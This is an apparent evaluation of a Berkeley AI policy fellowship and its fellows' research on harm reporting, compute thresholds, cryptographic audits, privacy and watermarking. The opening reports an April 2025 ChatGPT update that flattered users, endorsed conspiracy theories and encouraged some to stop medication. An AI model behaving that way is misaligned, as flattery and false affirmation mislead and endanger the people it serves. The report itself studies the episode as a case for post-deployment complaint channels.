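*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea beyond discrimination. It begins with an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage some people to stop taking medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. Problems that affect few people or are too dull to post about would not get that attention, so the paper proposes permanent channels for complaints about a particular system. A hospital, for example, could collect clinicians' reports about software that writes up appointments, discover that it often gets medication schedules wrong, and warn staff and the supplier.

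The proposal resembles existing policy. The EU's AI Act provides for individual complaints, and US agencies run reporting systems for vaccines and aviation. But Dai and colleagues knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI, so they had not yet persuaded anyone to build one at scale.

The harm-reports paper appeared in February 2025, in the academic year after Dai's fellowship, and she presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. She also had a National Science Foundation fellowship, and ML Anthology's *Dai, Jessica* lists three other papers from 2024. She would have published without the Hub, but its funding may have given her time to work on this subject, which is closer to policy than most of the other papers listed there.

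### Gupta: regulating data as well as models

Some rules for powerful AI models apply to those trained with more than a set amount of computation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act set it at 10²⁵. Gupta, Walker and colleagues argue in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) that these thresholds pick out the wrong models because they don't account for data. By their estimates, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were above the European threshold, but no model they examined reached the American one.

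Their main example is a test in which a model must mark the object in a picture that matches a description. A model with 170 million parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, scored 81.7, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. They add that researchers improved accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year while cutting computation by 42%. But that cut is in the computation used to classify a single image, and the legal thresholds count all the computation used in training.

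These examples show that a small specialised model can beat a larger general one at a narrow task. They are weaker evidence against the thresholds, because regulators aim those at models with a wide range of abilities. The paper's point about data is more convincing. In its example, even an enormous model trained only on Shakespeare might never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

Gupta and his co-authors would therefore use existing laws on personal information, classified material and child abuse images to keep dangerous data out of models. They also want developers to document where their data came from. These measures work best against what they call retrieval, when a model reproduces something it has seen. The measures work less well against derivation, when a model combines harmless facts into something dangerous, because no single item in the data would look suspicious. A user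 can also supply new documents after training, so a regulator would have to monitor how people use the model too.

The paper defines basic terms such as "parameter" and "inference" in boxes, which suggests the authors wanted policymakers to read it. The authors included Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, and Andrew Reddie, a faculty co-director of CLTC until 2023. Their involvement gave the paper a better chance of reaching officials than most student papers have. The US government has since repealed the 2023 order, but the repeal covered far more than the threshold, so it isn't evidence that the paper persuaded anyone.

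Gupta and colleagues credit the National Science Foundation, the US Department of Defense and several other funders, but not the Hub. The paper came out in September 2024, soon after the fellowship, and its topic differs considerably from that of the disaster-response project. It cites 2019 work by Gupta on image analysis for uses such as damage assessment, so his disaster-response research began years before the fellowship. It is unclear whether he has held a government post. If he already worked with officials before 2023, the Hub's introductions to policymakers would have added little.

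### Ikeokwu and Peters: projects without a traced paper

No publications from Ikeokwu's or Peters's fellowships have been found yet. The lack of one from Peters is the larger gap, because she was the only fellow from outside computer science and her topic, how artists resist image generators, was the subject of an ongoing political dispute. A paper or brief on it could have reached a different audience from the other fellows' technical work.

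### Policharla: auditing a model without seeing it

Under the Affordable Care Act, American health insurers may set premiums using only location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependents. Policharla (2024) used this rule to explain his research in a plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. An auditor checking an insurer's model would normally need to see the model and its training data. The insurer may withhold them to protect trade secrets. It also usually pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

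In the slides for a talk, *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Policharla and his co-authors also point out that a company could pass the audit and then use a different model. In a financial audit, everyone sees the same certified balance sheet, but an insurance customer sees only a quote and cannot tell which model produced it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this audit, the insurer would first publish two commitments, one to its training data and one to its model. A commitment works like a sealed envelope whose contents the auditor cannot see and the insurer cannot later change. The insurer then proves that the sealed data has some stated property, such as enough records from each age group, and that running an agreed training method on that data produces the sealed model. The auditor checks both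 proofs with a computer program, without seeing the data or the model. Afterwards, the insurer can attach to each quote a proof that the same model produced it. Anyone can check these proofs, so customers do not have to trust the auditor.

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel, Policharla and colleagues built the part that covers training. In one existing technique, the company simulates a group of parties who do the calculation together, each holding only a fragment of the data. The company seals a record of what each party did, and the auditor picks some records at random to inspect.

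The researchers used 512 parties, of which the auditor inspects about 64, too few to reconstruct the data. But to fake the result, the company would have to tamper with about half of the parties, so each inspected record has a roughly even chance of exposing the fraud. The chance that none of the 64 exposes it is about 1 in 2⁶⁴.

This technique lets the company produce a proof quickly, but the proof grows as large as the calculation. Another family of methods, zkSNARKs, gives tiny proofs, but each takes at least a thousand times as long to produce as the training. The researchers combined the two, using the imaginary parties for awkward steps such as rounding and zkSNARKs for the additions and multiplications.

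They tested it on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, or about 4 gigabytes of data. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Training it normally took about one second.

| Stage | Company's time | Auditor's time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation before the data arrives | not measured | not measured | under 140 MB (estimate) |
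| Checks on the data | 3,690 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5.3 MB |
| Proof of training | 518 seconds | 24 seconds | 196 MB |

The company therefore spent about 4,200 times as long on the two measured stages as on training. The full process would take longer, because the researchers did not build the preparation stage, which they expect to take the company a long time. Still, 70 minutes is reasonable for a model that decides on loans or premiums, and the auditor needs less than half a minute.

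Honest training is harder to prove for large models. *zkDL* (2023), a separate system for neural networks, needed under a second to prove each training step for a network with 10 million parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) also addressed the problem. Large language models have thousands of times more parameters than the *zkDL* network and train for far more steps. For these models, Garg and colleagues suggest a narrower use, in which a company that adds a small model on top of a large one could prove that it trained the small part honestly.

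A valid proof covers only the statement that the regulator asks for. Policharla notes that permitted factors such as age and location can reveal a customer's race or gender, so a proof that the insurer used only permitted factors would not show that its prices are fair. The proof also cannot show that the records were accurate. Regulators would have to define fairness and data quality precisely enough for a computer to check, and according to the slides, the new AI laws leave such technical details open.

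Garg and colleagues presented *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* in Copenhagen in November 2023, less than three months into the fellowship, so they must have done most of the research earlier. The paper's official record lists the National Science Foundation as sponsor. The Hub is more likely to have influenced the summary Policharla published in January 2024, midway through the fellowship, which explains to non-cryptographers how the method could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. He may not have stayed with the subject, since at least four of the 2025 papers in his publication list, *Guru-Vamsi Policharla*, deal with other problems in cryptography, such as keeping pending blockchain transactions private.

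## The third cohort, 2024–25, and what followed

The Hub's third cohort was more varied than the second, which had been mostly computer scientists. Syomantak Chaudhuri, Jaiden Fairoze and Ezinne Nwankwo were doctoral students in Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences, and Laura Pathak was a doctoral student in social welfare. Mengyu "Ruby" Han was a master's student at the Goldman School of Public Policy. Audrey Mitchell was the only law student in any of the three cohorts.

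Chaudhuri credits the Hub in a 2025 paper, though he and Fairoze had started their research before the fellowship. Much less is public about the other four. Chaudhuri still listed Berkeley as his affiliation in September 2025, but it is unclear where the others went, or whether any government, court or company used the cohort's work.

### Chaudhuri: letting people set their own privacy

Suppose a health app publishes the average weight of its users. Anyone who knows every weight but one can work out the last. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to the result, and a number called ε (epsilon) sets how strong the protection is.

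In the version Chaudhuri studied, each person i chooses a separate limit, εᵢ. Changing only that person's record can alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^εᵢ, where e is about 2.718. For someone who chooses ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so a result with a 10% probability could rise to about 11%. For someone who chooses ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so the same result could rise to about 74%. The published average therefore reveals very little about the first person but could reveal a lot about the second.

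Stronger privacy needs more noise, which makes the average less accurate. *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands* (Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade, 2023) gives a formula for the worst-case error. If n people all choose the same ε and the data run from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is at most 1/(4n) + 2/(n²ε²). The first term comes from the limited sample and the second from the noise. On a scale of 0 to 100, with 100 people, this gives a typical error of up to 15 points at ε = 0.1 and about 5 points at ε = 2. With 10,000 people, both errors are about half a point, so large organisations that only want an average lose little accuracy by using strong privacy.

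When people choose different limits, the most cautious users largely determine the accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 people choose 0.1 and the rest choose anything from 0.5 to no privacy at all. The best method gives all the others a limit of 0.18. Using their data more freely would reduce the noise, but the average would depend too heavily on a few people. The company can therefore give these users more privacy than they asked for without losing accuracy.

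This result assumes that people's privacy choices are unrelated to their data. That is doubtful for weight, since very heavy or very light people may want more privacy. *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* (Chaudhuri and Courtade, 2025) shows that the usual definition of privacy fails when choices and data are related, because it limits what a result reveals about a person's data but not what it reveals about their choice of ε. If only very heavy users choose 0.1, anyone who learns that a user chose 0.1 also learns that the user is very heavy.

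Their alternative protects a person's data and privacy choice together. Under it, adding one person to a dataset can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Companies can apply it without knowing how privacy choices relate to the data.

The drawback is bias. Someone who chooses ε = 0 must have no effect on the result, so even a simple count of users cannot be right on average. In another example, ten people with a value of 0 demand complete privacy, ten with a value of 1 choose ε = 1, and ten with a value of 2 want no privacy. The true average is 1, but one proposed method gives about 1.6 because it ignores the first ten and gives the last ten the most weight.

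Chaudhuri and Courtade found no public dataset of people's privacy choices, so they used GPT-4o to generate about 2,200 pairs of weights and choices. Of the five methods they compared, only one had an error that shrank towards zero as the sample grew. That method, a version of one other researchers proposed in 2015, randomly leaves out records and is more likely to omit those of people who want more privacy. In a second test, on synthetic education data, no method's error disappeared. The tests show how the methods perform when data and privacy choices are strongly linked, but not whether real people's choices follow such a pattern.

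According to the CITRIS Policy Lab, Chaudhuri's symposium talk covered how users could set their own privacy thresholds "without compromising model reliability". The 2023 result partly supports that claim for simple averages, but the 2025 paper shows it does not hold in general. A regulator that required personal privacy settings might get statistics that under-represent the people who value privacy most. Chaudhuri and Courtade point out that a uniform setting has a similar problem, because people who find it too weak may not use the service at all.

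The 2025 paper acknowledges the Hub's support for Chaudhuri. He had published on personal privacy limits by 2023, and in July 2024 he and Courtade released *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated*, which examined the link between data and privacy choices. The Hub therefore supported a line of research already under way.

### Fairoze: watermarks that anyone can check

A company that runs a language model can watermark the model's text with a pattern that software can detect but readers do not notice. Most schemes use the same secret key to add and detect the watermark, so anyone who wants to check a text must send it to the company and trust the answer. But a patient may not want to share a medical summary, and a court could hardly rely on a company accused of generating harmful text to test that text. The company cannot publish the key, because anyone could then add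 the watermark to text the model did not produce.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem with digital signatures. The company creates signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with the matching public key.

The model first writes a passage as usual. The company's software reduces the passage to a short code, called a hash, and signs it with the secret key. The signature is a string of 0s and 1s, which the software hides in the text that follows, one digit per short block of words. A public formula assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible block. When the model writes a block with the wrong digit, the software discards it and has the model try again, so each block takes about two attempts on average.

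Anyone can check a text without the secret key or the model. They recompute the hash of the opening passage, use the formula to read the digits hidden in the later blocks, and test the signature with the public key. To fake a watermark, an attacker would have to forge the signature, which is computationally infeasible, or copy a long stretch of watermarked text.

The method needs a lot of text. If a signature had 300 digits and each block had ten tokens (words or parts of words), the watermark would take up 3,000 tokens, too many for most chatbot answers. The model must also have a choice of wording, which it lacks in passages such as well-known quotations. Fairoze and his co-authors added error correction, which can compensate for a limited number of these passages.

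A determined user can remove the watermark fairly easily by rewording the text, because it survives only if a long enough stretch stays exactly the same. The paper cites a proof that, in general, no watermark can survive every rewording that keeps the meaning. A missing watermark is also poor evidence that a person wrote the text, because it could come from a model whose owner does not use watermarks.

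Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues turned to images in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025). C2PA, the leading industry standard, attaches a signed record of an image's origin to the file. Anyone can check the record, but it is easily lost when people share the image online. The researchers wanted to put the signature in the image itself and have it survive ordinary changes such as compression.

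In their design, software makes a numerical summary of how an image looks, signs it, and hides the summary and signature in the image. A checker makes a new summary of the image, compares it with the hidden one and tests the signature. The researchers proved that this would work if different-looking images always had different summaries. But with current image models, an attacker can subtly alter a fake image until its summary matches that of a genuine one, then reuse the genuine image's signature. Better-performing models were somewhat harder to fool, but the link was weak.

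The difficulty remained more than a year later. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (October 2026) describes the image design as possible in principle but impractical until the numerical summaries become harder to fool. Researchers have since tried other approaches for text, including a 2026 scheme in which the model favours some words from a public list and others from a private one.

The Hub seems to have contributed little to either paper. The first came out in October 2023, almost a year before the fellowship, and does not list the Hub as a funder. Fairoze did the image research as an intern at Google DeepMind, which has its own watermarking system, SynthID. The company was therefore well placed to use his findings, but it is unclear whether it did.

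It is also unclear whether watermarks were Policharla's fellowship project. The CITRIS Policy Lab described his topic as verifying the provenance of "AI systems", but CITRIS's *2025 UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium* lists "cryptography for AI auditing". The second description is closer to his work on zero-knowledge proofs the year before.

### Han and Mitchell: AI incidents and legal proceedings

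Han studied how to find and document cases in which AI systems cause harm, so that governments can base their policies on evidence. The choice of source matters because news reports tend to reveal different kinds of failure from users' complaints, which Dai had studied. It is unclear which sources Han recommended, or whether she published her findings.

Mitchell examined safeguards for the use of AI in legal proceedings, which could mean AI-generated evidence, court filings that lawyers write with a chatbot, or judges' own use of AI. A committee on evidence rules might act on her advice if it concerned evidence, while a bar association could set standards for lawyers. Jin's research on public defenders had covered software used as evidence, but it is unclear whether Mitchell built on it.

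Han and Mitchell were both studying for professional degrees, where students often write briefs or articles for specialist readers. Computer scientists usually post their papers online before publication, which makes their work much easier to find. The lack of a known paper from either of them is therefore weak evidence that they produced less.

### Nwankwo and Pathak: AI in public services

Nwankwo developed guidance for using data-driven tools responsibly in social services. *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025) is about the same subject, though it is unclear whether she worked on it. The paper examines whether street outreach in New York City helps homeless people move towards housing. Outreach workers build relationships with people who refuse shelters. Qualitative research strongly supports their work, but very few quantitative studies have examined whether their clients find housing.

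A record of housing placements misses smaller steps, such as a client agreeing to apply for an identity document. Caseworkers may describe these steps in their notes, but reading thousands of notes takes a long time. The researchers had people label some notes and trained a language model to measure progress in the rest. They then used these measurements to estimate the effect of outreach.

A city that relied on such estimates could make serious mistakes. Outreach workers focus on the people who are hardest to help, so a simple comparison could make outreach look useless or even harmful. More detailed notes could also lead the model to overestimate progress. As one safeguard, the researchers met monthly with social work experts to keep the study useful to the organisation that provided the notes.

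Pathak studied how to involve stakeholders effectively in the development and use of AI. Her topic complements Nwankwo's, because social service clients rarely have a say in which software an agency buys. It is unclear what she recommended or whether she published it.

### The 2025 symposium

All six fellows presented their research at the Hub's symposium on 22 April 2025. Bay Area Science's *UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium 2025* lists it as running from 3:30 to 5 pm in the Banatao Auditorium on campus. Splitting the 90 minutes equally between the keynote and six talks would have given each speaker less than 13 minutes, enough to introduce an idea to an official but not to go through a policy proposal in detail.

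In his keynote, Gideon Lichfield discussed technology journalism and the responsibility of policymakers and innovators to align AI with public values. The CITRIS Policy Lab reported that policymakers attended, but it did not name them, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them later worked on a related law or rule.

### The Hub since 2025

The Hub does not appear to have taken any fellows since the third cohort, but neither host is known to have announced that the Hub has closed. As of 30 November 2026, CITRIS's list of policy news had no announcement of a new cohort or a closure. As of June 2026, its past events included no 2026 symposium. CLTC could have announced something separately.

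There is little other evidence, and it is mixed. The Future of Life Institute (2023) described the Hub as supporting "annual cohorts", which suggests that it expected the fellowship to continue. The CITRIS Policy Lab's guide to technology policy at Berkeley still listed the Hub as a one-year fellowship in October 2025. By March 2026, CITRIS was writing about the three cohorts in the past tense. The Hub's known grants date from 2022 and 2023 and may have run out, but neither host has publicly given that as a reason.

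The only leadership news on the CITRIS list is that Nonnecke, one of the Hub's directors, joined the five-member board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, in February 2025, during the third cohort's year. CITRIS did not say whether this affected her role at the Hub. She could now help shape privacy rules while Chaudhuri was working on privacy, but there is no evidence that his research reached the agency.

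CITRIS has since expanded its work with the California government. In October 2025 it invited students from its four campuses to apply for the Responsible Technology Fellows program, which places them in the California Department of Technology and other state departments. CITRIS's *Apply now* describes the work as mostly remote, about ten hours a week from January to May 2026, at $25 an hour. State staff interviewed the candidates. According to CITRIS's *Shaping California's Digital Future*, the program began with money from the governor's budget, and the state's chief information officer attended the final event in May. CITRIS opened applications for 2026–27 that October.

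CITRIS does not describe this program as the Hub's successor. Unlike the Hub, it accepts undergraduates, and its students work for a department instead of developing their own research. A state agency is therefore certain to see their work, whereas Hub fellows had to find interested officials. But the fellows had more freedom to study questions that no agency had asked.

### How the hosts reported the results

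The March 2026 notice is the closest thing CITRIS has published to an overall assessment of the Hub. In it, CITRIS credits the fellows with "actionable governance in niche career fields" and with helping to "embed technical defense into national policy", but doesn't name a fellow, a policy or a country.

The second claim is hard to match to any fellow. If "defense" means the military, it may refer to Gupta, because the US Department of Defense helped fund his paper on data and AI governance. If it means technical safeguards, Policharla's proofs or Fairoze's watermarks would fit better. But no known national policy uses any of this work. The best-documented influence on national guidance came from the Hub's staff, through their work for NIST. CITRIS directs readers to CLTC for more about the fellows' research, so CLTC may have published the details.

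The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was much more specific about its twelve 2024 fellows. Christopher Covino wrote recommendations on a NIST document and the Secure AI Act, and continued to advise the US government's cybersecurity agency. Rida Fayyaz classified safeguards for AI agents and then took a job in responsible AI at Microsoft. Three others worked on European AI policy with The Future Society, a nonprofit, during the fellowship and joined its staff afterwards.

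Readers could use these details to investigate further, for example by comparing Covino's recommendations with NIST's final text or asking The Future Society whether it would have hired the three fellows anyway. The account is limited evidence because IAPS was describing its own programme and did not say whether any institution adopted the fellows' advice. Several fellows also returned to jobs or degrees they had already begun.

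The comparison is a little unfair to the Hub, because many IAPS fellows were already professionals who could move into policy jobs within months, while most Hub fellows had years of doctoral study ahead of them. A similar list published in 2023 would mostly have shown fellows who were still students. But by March 2026, nearly three years had passed since the first cohort finished, and even a sentence on each fellow would have made the Hub's claims easier to check.
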